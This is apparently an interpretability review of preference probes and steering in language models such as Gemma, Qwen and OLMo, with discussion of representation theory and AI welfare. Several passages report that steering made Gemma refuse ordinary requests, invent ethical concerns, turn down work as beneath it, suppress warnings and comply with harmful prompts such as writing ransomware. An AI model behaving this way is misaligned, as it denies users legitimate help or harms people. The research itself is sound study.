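However, the score rose only when the word appeared in the assistant's own reply, not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the direction as the model's confidence that it is on the right track, rather than the desirability of the word. This interpretation could also fit the evil persona's flip, which appears only after Gemma has apparently carried out the request, since a harmful reply is on track for Damien Kross but not for the assistant. The interpretation fits the cheese and biography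 tests less well, because those probes are applied to the task before any reply.

Training changes the model as well as its preferences, which makes scores from before and after training harder to compare. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg, 2026) keeps both the weights and the visible text fixed. Berg used steering to attach a positive or negative activation pattern to one of two otherwise meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let the model choose between the zones. The model's choices depended on the hidden pattern even when every visible token was identical. This dependence was nearly absent in a base model and emerged during direct preference optimisation.

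Berg's experiment measures choices, but its design could also test a preference probe. A researcher would train the probe on ordinary tasks and then compare its scores for the two zones. A difference in wording could not explain a higher score for the zone the model picks. The added pattern could still raise the score directly if it pointed partly along the preference direction, so the researcher would have to remove that component before adding the pattern and confirm that the model's choices still changed.

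## Whether the model uses the direction when it chooses

A probe's score can track every change in a model's preferences without affecting its choices. The residual stream carries far more information than later layers use, and a probe can pick up any of it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two coordinates of the activation that both rise with how much the model favours a task, but the layers that produce the choice use only x₂. A probe on x₁ would predict the choices well, but changing x₁ would not change any of them.

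To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations during a run and see how the model's choice changes. Steering adds a multiple of the direction w to the activation x, giving x + αw, and tests whether this is enough to change the choice. Ablation subtracts the component along w, giving x − (w·x)w when w has length 1, and tests whether the choice depended on that component. Activation patching copies the activation at a given layer and token from one run into another, and tests whether it contains the information that determines the choice. Patching uses values that the model itself produced, but it usually copies the whole activation, so researchers can't attribute the effect to one direction.

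Steering and ablation can give different results. Steering along a direction the model hardly uses may still change its choices when the added vector is much larger than the natural differences between tasks, and ablating a direction the model does use may have no effect if other directions carry the same information.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* that a model doesn't always use the information that can be read from its activations. They used INLP to remove a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then measured how far its accuracy at predicting words fell from the original level of roughly 94%. Any damage to the activations might have lowered accuracy, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

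| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect whether a word started a phrase, but removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions.

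Elazar and colleagues count a removal as evidence of use only if it hurts performance more than removing random directions does. A negative result applies only to the layer they edited, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on whether the word BERT has to predict is hidden. When it was hidden, removing phrase-boundary information lowered BERT's score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with less than half a point for random directions.

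### Steering Gemma's choices

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma while it read a prompt offering two tasks. At layer 23, they added the preference direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it from those at the other's. When the size of this change was 6% of the average length of the activation vector, Gemma picked the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering with the preference direction gave a similar result when one task was harmful and the other benign.

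Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were benign, steering against one could stop Gemma from picking it altogether, but steering toward one made Gemma pick it only slightly more often. Gilg and colleagues think this is probably because most benign tasks already rank high in Gemma's preferences.

The researchers chose the layer and strength partly by exploration. They picked layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the main effect on a second set of 150. Two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. They tested pushes of up to 5% on the first set, and chose 6% as the top of the reported range after seeing the results on the second. The figures may therefore be slightly too favourable, but these choices are very unlikely to have produced an effect this large.

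The early post on the project found a much weaker effect. A 3% push shifted the probability of a choice by about 17 percentage points, even though the post used only pairs on which Gemma was undecided, which should be the easiest to shift. The weaker push may explain part of the difference, but the layer probably explains more. The post used a direction from layer 31, but the later study found that steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26.

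Steering also helps test whether the direction tracks compliance with a persona prompt. Under the evil persona, adding the direction to a benign task's tokens made Gemma pick that task over a harmful one. If the direction encoded obedience to the prompt, adding it to either task's tokens should have favoured the harmful task. Across six personas, steering moved the rate at which Gemma chose a task from about 5% to 95% on average.

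The direction might still encode how prominent a task is, and Gemma might pick whichever task stands out. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. One could test it by asking Gemma which task it would rather avoid. Raising a task along the direction should make Gemma name it less often if the direction encodes how much Gemma favours a task, and more often if it encodes prominence.

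### Where a probe reads well and where steering works

The same method hardly worked on Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities with a correlation of 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer. Yet steering upward rather than downward changed the probability of picking a task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Much stronger steering, up to twice the average length of the activation vector, gave differences of 0.05 to 0.17 with no clear trend. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, too few to measure a small effect precisely but enough to detect one as large as Gemma's.

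Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and that steering along one direction tends to be weaker in such models. They may also have missed the right layers. Gemma responded best to steering between about 27% and 42% of the way through the network, and none of the six layers they tried in Qwen (at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%) fell in that range.

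Steering at a single layer may also not be enough to change behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that adding probe weights at one layer shifted the probe's reading there, but the shift faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers made the shift last until the output.

The best layers for reading and steering can differ within one model too. Gemma's probe is most accurate at layer 32, but steering works best at layer 23. Past layer 35, steering has almost no effect, although a probe can still read the utilities. Padia found a more extreme case with Steering Arena's pro-human direction. The direction separated held-out pairs perfectly at all five layers he tested, from 16 to 48 of OLMo's 64. Steering worked well at layer 24, but at layer 32 strong steering was unstable or had the reverse effect, and at layers 40 and 48 steering did very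 little.

A late layer can fully encode the preference but have too few layers after it for a change there to affect the choice. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) proposes a simple rule that steering needs both readable information and enough remaining layers. In three multimodal models, the best layer for a probe was between 29% and 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering was between 48% and 74%. For one of these models, however, the rule predicted a steering peak nine layers earlier than the actual one.

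*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no consistent relationship in speech models between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering at that layer. The rank correlation across layers was 0.004 for the speaker's gender in Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT. Researchers therefore have to choose the steering layer by testing steering at different layers, preferably on different pairs from those they use to report the effect.

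### Patching the end of the user's message

Gilg and colleagues used patching to look for where Gemma stores its choice. They ran a prompt with two tasks, recorded the activation at the token that closes the user's turn, and pasted it into a run with the tasks in the opposite order. Patching this token at all layers flipped the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half the choices from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect at layer 35.

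This fits the steering results. Gemma may evaluate the tasks at their own tokens in roughly layers 17 to 26, record its choice at the end of the message, and read that record before layer 35. Gilg and colleagues call the evidence for this storage tentative.

However, a record of the choice may not represent a preference. In a smaller test, patches flipped about 84% of choices when the two prompts contained the same tasks. They still flipped about 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so the patch must carry some information about position, such as "pick the second option". Gilg and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to the identity of the favoured task. That explanation is hard to reconcile with pairs in which Gemma favours the same task in both orders, since a signal for that task should keep Gemma's choice from flipping.

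A narrower patch would test the preference direction itself. A researcher could replace only the component along w,

x + (w·x′ − w·x)w,

where x is an activation at the less favoured task's tokens and x′ the corresponding one for the favoured task. She would make the opposite change at the favoured task's tokens. The two tasks would then exchange scores, and each score would stay within its natural range. If Gemma's choice often flipped, this would be better evidence of ordinary use than a large push. Tigges and colleagues used a similar exchange to test sentiment directions.

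### Removing the direction

If Gemma relied only on the preference direction, removing it should change many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from every token at one or more layers, including layer 23, and compared Gemma's most common choice over three runs with its choice before the removal. The choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction left only about 75% to 96% of choices the same. By the standard of Elazar and colleagues, these results are not evidence that Gemma uses the direction.

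Gilg and colleagues suggest two explanations. The one they consider simpler is that the choice depends on many directions. Gemma can then choose without this one, while removing a random direction may disrupt others that the choice depends on. The other explanation is that removing any one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. That is hard to reconcile with the random removals, which changed up to a quarter of the choices by removing one direction.

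The comparison may also be unfair, because removing a direction w changes an activation x by |w·x|, which can differ greatly between directions of the same length. If Gemma's activations have a larger component along the random directions than along the preference direction, the random removals are bigger edits. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by choosing random directions whose components have the same average size as the preference direction's, and by setting each component to its average over many prompts instead of to zero.

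Redundancy could also explain the result. Iterative projection had shown that a new probe can predict Gemma's preferences on familiar topics almost as well after one probe's direction is removed, so later layers may also be able to recover the preference from other directions.

To test whether Gemma uses preference directions when it chooses, a researcher could remove a growing set of directions that predict preference and compare the effect on its choices with the effect of removing equally many matched random directions. If choices changed much more than under the random removals, Gemma would depend on something in that set, though not necessarily on preference. If choices stayed the same even after the removals left no linear probe able to recover the utilities, Gemma would not be relying on linearly readable preference at the layers and tokens edited. Removing many directions also damages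 other features, so the researcher would need to check that Gemma could still understand the tasks.

Projecting the probe's weight vector out of the activations generally leaves utility linearly readable. LEACE could prevent this by removing a single dimension, if utility were the feature to erase. But with fewer training tasks than activation coordinates, some information about utility would remain in the activations on new tasks.

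### Choices that follow hidden valence

The zone experiment by Berg and co-author Caspar Kaiser provides separate evidence that models act on internal states absent from the text. The model first wrote six short passages about each zone without steering. Berg and Kaiser then passed the same text through the model again, adding a valence direction only at the tokens for one zone. When the model chose, the only difference from steering was in the KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens that attention uses in processing later ones.

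In one example with OLMo-2-32B, hidden positive steering raised the log-odds of the steered zone from 1.78 to 3.53. This is a rise in probability from about 86% to 97% if the model had to name one of the two zones. Across many sessions, more positive steering made the model favour the steered zone more. The effect was robust in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

Prominence can't explain these results. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question. In the five models with a robust effect, the indoor/outdoor, large/small and fast/slow directions had smaller effects than valence. OLMo also used a tool to cancel strongly negative steering in about 35% of the rounds where it could, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering.

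The hidden valence seems to be tied to the zone more than to the model's own experience of it. Steering passages about visits by someone called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. Steering also changed which zone the model predicted a third person would choose, although that person had visited neither. The model may therefore represent the zone as good for anyone, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model likes it.

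These results concern a valence direction, not one trained on choices. Berg and Kaiser built it by subtracting the average activation on passages about negative states, such as dread, from the average on passages about positive ones, such as contentment. They also removed ten directions along which activations vary strongly in neutral text. Other researchers find sentiment directions in much the same way. Berg and Kaiser's experiment therefore suggests that a pattern closely related to sentiment can change a model's choice, and that steering with a preference direction might work mainly through its sentiment component.

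The Gemma results are slight evidence against this, because steering with preference worked and steering with valence had no robust effect. But Berg and Kaiser steered Gemma at layer 31, outside the range where the preference direction worked best, and their zones were meaningless labels rather than tasks.

### Steering with the two parts of the direction

A direct test is to split the preference direction into a part that carries length and sentiment and a remainder, then steer with each. For length, the remainder has to be perpendicular to both c, the cross-covariance vector between activations and length, and v, the weights of a length probe. This is because the score along a direction w has covariance w·c with length, and adding αw to an activation changes the probe's output by α(w·v).

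The first condition alone isn't enough. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the score along (−0.8, 1) was uncorrelated with length, but adding that vector to an activation would lower the length probe's reading by 0.8.

With c′ and v′ as the corresponding vectors for sentiment, the split is

p = the projection of w onto the space spanned by c, v, c′ and v′

r = w − p.

The remainder r is perpendicular to all four vectors, so p contains everything in w that covaries linearly with length or sentiment, or that changes either probe's reading.

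The researcher would scale p and r to the same length before steering, because the longer part would otherwise have a larger effect simply by being longer. If w has length 1 and p has length 0.3, then r has length √(1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.95. Scaling p up shows whether it can affect the model's choices, but overstates how much it contributes to the effect of w. She should therefore also steer with each part at its original length.

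To measure the effect on choices, she would add each part of the direction to one task's tokens and subtract it from the other's, as Gilg and colleagues did with the whole direction. She would measure the effects on reply length and tone separately, using prompts with only one task, because with two tasks steering could change the reply's length just by making the model pick the task that needs a longer answer. She would also steer with a random direction of the same magnitude to measure how much any push of that size affects the output.

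| Outcome | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The remainder changes choices but not length or tone | Choices respond to something in the direction besides length and sentiment |
| Only the length-and-sentiment part changes choices | The original effect came through that part, either as a shortcut or because sentiment is a component of preference |
| Both parts change choices | Either part can affect choices, and steering at the original sizes shows which contributed more |
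| The remainder changes choices and also tone | The split missed some of the sentiment, or the model writes more warmly about tasks it favours |
| Neither part changes choices | The effect may need both parts together, or the push may be too weak |

The first outcome would be the best evidence for a preference signal separate from these two features. But it wouldn't rule out other shortcuts, since r could still encode harmfulness, phrasing or difficulty.

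Nobody seems to have published this test for a direction trained on a model's own choices. The whole direction does affect tone. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma downwards along it on open-ended prompts, the model refused ordinary requests and invented safety concerns. When they steered it upwards, it asserted its own preferences and turned down work as beneath it. Its stated willingness to do a task went from 0 to 12, beyond both ends of the 1 to 10 scale. These replies differ in both tone and stance, so they can't show which part of the direction caused the change.

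Padia's work on Steering Arena comes closest to testing this, because he projected length and sentiment out of the pro-human direction before steering with it. Adding the remaining direction made OLMo's text more considerate, though he hadn't finished collecting blind human ratings of the outputs. He didn't report steering with the part he had removed, so we can't compare their effects.

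## From a residual direction to a preference representation

Suppose a direction passes every control and also steers the model's choices. To conclude that the model represents preference along it, a researcher needs an argument like this:

1. The direction predicts the model's choices after controls for descriptive features.
2. The controls cover the descriptive features that matter.
3. An evaluative representation would produce such a direction.
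4. Nothing else would explain the results as well.

The prediction is the least doubtful part, although the case for it rests on Gemma's high raw correlation instead of a residualised one.

An evaluative representation might not produce a residual direction. A model could store the value of a task nonlinearly, or compare two tasks feature by feature without giving either one a value. Its choices could still be consistent, but a linear probe might not find a value. Failing to find a residual direction is therefore weak evidence that a model has no preferences.

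A linear probe can also produce a value that the model has not yet computed. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, a for how much a task resembles a story and b for how funny it is. The two are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and the model's utility is u = 0.6a + 0.8b. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) predicts utility perfectly, although both coordinates only describe the task. The probe combines them into a utility, which the model may do only in later layers, when it makes a choice.

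### The problem of complete control

The direction cannot still predict choices if the controls are complete. In a fixed context, a model's utility for a task depends only on the task's text. Controlling for every property of the text that affects utility would leave only measurement noise, which no direction could predict. In the example, controlling for a leaves 0.8b in both the utility and the probe's score, so their partial correlation is still 1. Controlling for b as well leaves nothing in either. The results would be the same for a model that did compute a value.

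Two options can't differ in value without differing in some other way, a principle philosophers call supervenience. So no evaluative representation, however good, could pass a control for every descriptive feature.

Activations have a similar limit. In their work on conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues treat a representation as a deterministic function of the input, so someone with the whole text and unlimited computation would learn nothing more from the activations. Activations can improve on a baseline only because the baseline uses a limited set of features or can combine them only in limited ways.

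The size of a residual therefore partly measures how incomplete the controls are. The apparent gain of Gemma's probe fell by about half when a stronger text encoder replaced the small one as the baseline. Controls can rule out particular explanations, such as word count, but they can't show that whatever remains is preference.

A better way to separate evaluation from description is to look at how a representation responds to context and how the model uses it. Suppose a prompt makes the model dislike humour, so that its utility becomes u′ = 0.6a − 0.8b. The tasks are as funny as before, so a and b stay the same, and the old probe's scores correlate at 0.6² − 0.8² = −0.28 with the new utilities. If another model had a third coordinate, e, that always equalled its current utility, a probe that read only e would predict the new utilities perfectly.

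An ordinary ridge probe trained on that second model would fall in between. In the original context, e equals 0.6a + 0.8b, so the two are identical in the training data, and the penalty makes the probe take half its score from e and half from a and b. After the humour prompt, the score is 0.5u + 0.5u′, which correlates at 0.6 with both the new utilities and the old ones. This could explain why Gemma's scores only partly follow a change of persona, and why training on several personas helps.

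To be evaluative, a representation has to play the right part in the model's own choices, as well as depend on context. A context-dependent representation such as "a task that this character would like" is still a description of the task and the prompt together, and a full description of both would again determine the choice. A model can work out what a character in a novel would like without choosing that thing itself.

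### Information and use

Gilg and colleagues include this causal role among their three tests for an evaluative representation, which should predict what the model prefers, change when the preference changes, and alter choices when a researcher steers along it. Patrick Butlin, the philosopher who supervised their work, has a forthcoming handbook chapter on desire in AI. On many philosophical views, a desire is an evaluative representation that drives behaviour, perhaps with further functional properties. By that standard, a direction that predicts choices without affecting them is not a desire. The evidence is therefore better for Gemma than for Qwen, where steering hardly worked.

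These tests resemble more general criteria for representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the model's choice. If a model picks each of two tasks equally often, its pick has an entropy of 1 bit. A probe that predicts the pick with an average loss of 0.6 bits on new data shows that the activations carry at least 0.4 bits of information about it. But carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature,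 but only the thermometer has the function of representing it.

To test whether a model uses information in an activation, Harding proposes an edit that makes the information harder to read while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model then performs worse, it was using the information. The edit has to make every plausible probe's output less certain. A probe is plausible if it could stand in for the way later layers read the activation, and Harding suggests considering only probes that are linear and no larger than necessary.

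By this standard, the ablation result can't show that Gemma doesn't use the information, because other linear probes could still decode the utilities after one direction was removed.

Harding's test also needs a measure of good performance, such as accuracy in judging whether sentences are grammatical. A choice between writing a story and filling in a form has no right answer, so the researcher could instead measure how often the edited model makes its usual choice. That would work as a test of use, but it would make the third criterion, the possibility of error, harder to apply.

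### What a mistaken preference would be

Harding includes error in her account because representations should help explain failures. In one of her examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. The explanation makes sense because "waltzes" is a noun there.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a similar case, in which probes recovered the state of an Othello board from a model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. The board's state does not depend on the model, so the activations can misrepresent it. Preference has no comparable independent state to check against, since the usual evidence for what a model prefers is its own choices. When the score and a choice disagree, a strong statistical relationship between them does not show which is wrong. *Misrepresentation as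 a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* makes this objection to accounts based on mutual information, because a state that misrepresents something should be wrong by the system's own standards, not just by an observer's.

The researcher could judge whether a score is mistaken by comparing it with the model's usual choices. Suppose Gemma normally avoids forms, but a form for booking a birthday party gets a high score because it mentions a party, and Gemma picks it. If Gemma avoids the same form when the title doesn't mention a party, the high score was a mistake. The researcher can also cause such mistakes deliberately by steering Gemma to pick a task it normally avoids.

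However, preferences depend on context. If every change of wording creates a new context with its own preferences, no score can be wrong. The researcher has to decide beforehand which changes count as a new context. She might say that a new persona can change the model's preferences but a new title for the same form cannot.

A researcher could also ask what the model would choose if it knew more about the options. A model that dislikes laborious work might give a high score to a six-word request for every prime below 10,000 because the request looks short. The researcher could let it start that task and an alternative, then offer the choice again. If the model switched to the alternative, the original score would have overstated how favourable the task was.

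Training might supply another standard of correctness. Harding draws on Shea's theory, in which a system's task is a behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. For a chat model trained on human ratings, a score might count as wrong when it leads the model to do something raters would mark down. But a direction judged by that standard might represent human approval instead of the model's preference.

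*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the possibility of error as a criterion because representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success or failure. It also objects to tying a representation to one task, because the resulting claims are less general. The second objection is reasonable for preference, since a direction that affected only choices between two prompts would be less like a preference than one that also affected refusals and stated willingness, as the direction in Gemma does.

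### A comparison with belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and each standard has a rough counterpart for preference.

| Standard | For a truth direction | For a preference direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It classifies claims correctly where the model should know the answer | It predicts choices between new tasks |
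| Coherence | Rephrasing a claim keeps its score, and negating it reverses the score | Rephrasing a task keeps its score |
| Uniformity | It works for cities, numbers and people alike | It works across topics and personas |
| Use | The model performs worse when its score for a claim is wrong | The model picks a different task when the scores change |

A probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that it detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable dataset. True claims may also be easy to verify online or widely believed in the West. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published truth probe that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. A preference probe has the same problem if the tasks a model favours are also the ones that users praise.

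Any direction automatically meets part of the coherence requirement for preference, because it gives each task a single number and so ranks tasks without cycles. This is true even of a direction that tracks only word count. Checking for cycles can therefore test the model's choices but not the direction. Rephrasing is a better test of the direction, since a preference score should stay about the same when a task's length and tone change but its meaning doesn't.

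Gemma's direction meets the uniformity criterion well across topics and moderately well across prompted personas. Qwen's probe failed to transfer to a version of Qwen fine-tuned as a sadist. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief representation. A model could likewise have consistent preferences without a single preference direction.

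### Rival contents

A direction that carries information about the model's choices and influences them might still represent something other than preference. The test items below distinguish preference from seven alternatives. The items are hypothetical, so the researcher would first have to confirm that the model makes the choices described.

| What the direction might encode | Test item | Score if it encodes preference | Score if it encodes the rival |
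|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness | A dull form that the model never refuses but rarely picks | Low | High |
| Harmlessness | A threatening letter, under a persona that likes writing them | High | Low |
| Truth or assent | A story about a Moon made of cheese, which the model picks over copying out true facts | Story higher | Facts higher |
| Happiness | A eulogy that the model picks over a cheerful jingle | Eulogy higher | Jingle higher |
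| Expected success | A hard proof that the model picks over a simple sum | Proof higher | Sum higher |
| Likely continuation | A disliked task that the model names when asked which one to give to a colleague | Low | High |
| Human approval | A pointless riddle that the model picks over a useful diet plan | Riddle higher | Diet plan higher |

Willingness is probably the closest alternative to preference as an interpretation of the direction. Gilg and colleagues found that steering upward raised Gemma's compliance with harmful prompts from 0% to 65%. Steering downward reduced compliance from 100% to 70% on benign prompts and to 35% on sensitive ones. But steering upward could also make Gemma turn down work as beneath it, which a willingness direction shouldn't do. Steering downward also didn't always produce refusals, so they distinguish their direction from the refusal direction that Arditi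 and colleagues identified in 2024.

Several results are also consistent with the direction representing harmlessness. Gilg and colleagues tested long prompts in which a routine request contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Steering upward on the passage containing the problem suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. In matched prompts without the problem, steering downward on the corresponding passage made Gemma invent an ethical issue in 49% of cases, compared with 2% when the steering was applied to a neutral passage of similar length.

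However, steering a harmlessness direction upward should make the evil persona less evil, but a language-model judge's average rating of its evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The default assistant's rating stayed at about 1.02 at every steering strength. The increase is easier to explain if the direction encodes what is good from the current character's point of view. The scores at the end of the user's message fit this reading less well, because there the evil persona only narrowed the gap between harmful and benign tasks. Harmlessness and willingness also need separate tests, since Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal.

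There is stronger evidence that the probes track truth or assent. Gilg and colleagues' probes were not trained on truth labels, yet they score true statements above false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores for true and false statements are normally distributed with equal variance, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

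One version of the test asked the models to say each statement, so one explanation is that they disfavour the task of saying something false. Another is that the probe measures assent, by picking up the valence-assent axis that Lu, Song and Wang identified in a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. That axis was the main direction of variation in the model's activations during value judgements.

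Truth in the ordinary sense can't explain choices between two requests for stories, because requests aren't true or false. Assent could explain them if it includes agreeing to do something as well as agreeing that something is so. But assent in this broader sense would be hard to distinguish from willingness, and the dull form would then be a better test than the story about the Moon.

Emotion concepts are a larger group of alternative explanations for a residual direction. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 of them in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing activations from stories written to express different emotions, and showed that these directions affect what the model writes. An apparent preference direction could be a mixture of several, such as interest, joy and the absence of disgust.

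*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) shows why researchers should compare a direction with those for related concepts. Martorell and Bianchi built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, then asked the models to rate themselves on each. Steering along a concept's probe usually changed its rating in the expected direction, but the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A preference score needs the same comparison, because a direction for interest might predict and steer choices at least as well.

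Expected success could explain why a model favours the kinds of task it does well. It is a weaker explanation for the effects of prompts, since "You hate cheese" doesn't make Gemma worse at maths problems about cheese. The personas of Gilg and colleagues also help separate preference from expected success. The mathematician's prompt describes a love of hard problems, and the slacker's describes a love of easy ones. The assistant's probe predicted both personas' preferences better than the assistant's own utilities did, although the prompts probably changed Gemma's abilities much less than its choices. But if the default assistant favours some tasks because it expects to do them well, controlling for expected success would be over-control.

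The model expresses its choice between tasks in text, so the direction might encode what the model will write about rather than which task it prefers. This is a serious possibility for steering, where adding the direction to the activations at a task's tokens might only make the model more likely to write about that task. It is less plausible for the probe's predictions, which come from single-task prompts, but those activations may still encode whether the model will carry out the task or decline it.

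Human approval is also difficult to separate from preference. A model trained on human ratings might represent how much a rater would like a reply and choose accordingly. This would explain why harmless tasks and true statements score highly. It explains less well why steering upward can lead the model to write ransomware and dismiss ordinary requests, since few raters would approve of either. A researcher could test this explanation further by having people rate the tasks themselves and checking whether the direction still predicts the model's choices when those choices disagree with the ratings.

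A direction could also mix these alternatives, such as willingness and interest. It might then pass a separate test for each one, because the other component would still match preference. Testing the direction on items where several alternatives differ from preference at once would make such a mistaken pass less likely.

### What it implies about welfare

Gilg and colleagues give welfare as one motive for their work. According to some theories of consciousness, evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for valenced experience, meaning experience that feels good or bad. According to several theories of moral patienthood, evaluative representations that causally influence choice are necessary but not sufficient for a being to matter morally for its own sake. Gilg and colleagues state that their experiments don't test consciousness or welfare, and they don't take the results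 to show that language models can have valenced experiences.

Finding that a model meets a necessary condition for welfare raises the probability of welfare less if the condition already seemed likely. On a theory that requires evaluative representations, becoming certain that the model has them changes the probability of welfare to its old value divided by the prior probability of the representations. Someone who thought welfare 5% likely and evaluative representations 50% likely should move to 10%. If she had already thought the representations 90% likely, she should move only to about 5.6%. Becoming certain that the model has none would reduce the probability to zero on such a theory, but a failed linear probe falls far short of justifying that certainty.

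The results also bear on what the welfare subject would be. Gilg and colleagues think that a subject for whom things can go well or badly must have broadly consistent preferences, so they consider personas better candidates than models, whose preferences change with the persona. On a rival view, a single agent lies behind all the personas. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs that probes trained on other personas were in fact detecting the assistant's preferences. After they controlled for the training persona and the active one, the scores most resembled the mathematician's preferences, followed by the assistant's, which were about level with those of two other personas. They found no clear evidence of a shared underlying set of preferences.

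Asking a model how it feels is an unreliable way to check what a direction means for its welfare. Martorell and Bianchi found that a rating question shifted their probes' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted them by the same amount. Over ten turns of conversation, the models' ratings of their own happiness rose on average while the wellbeing probe's scores fell. Where ratings had a significant positive association with a probe's score from before the question, that score explained an average of only 2% of the variance in the ratings.
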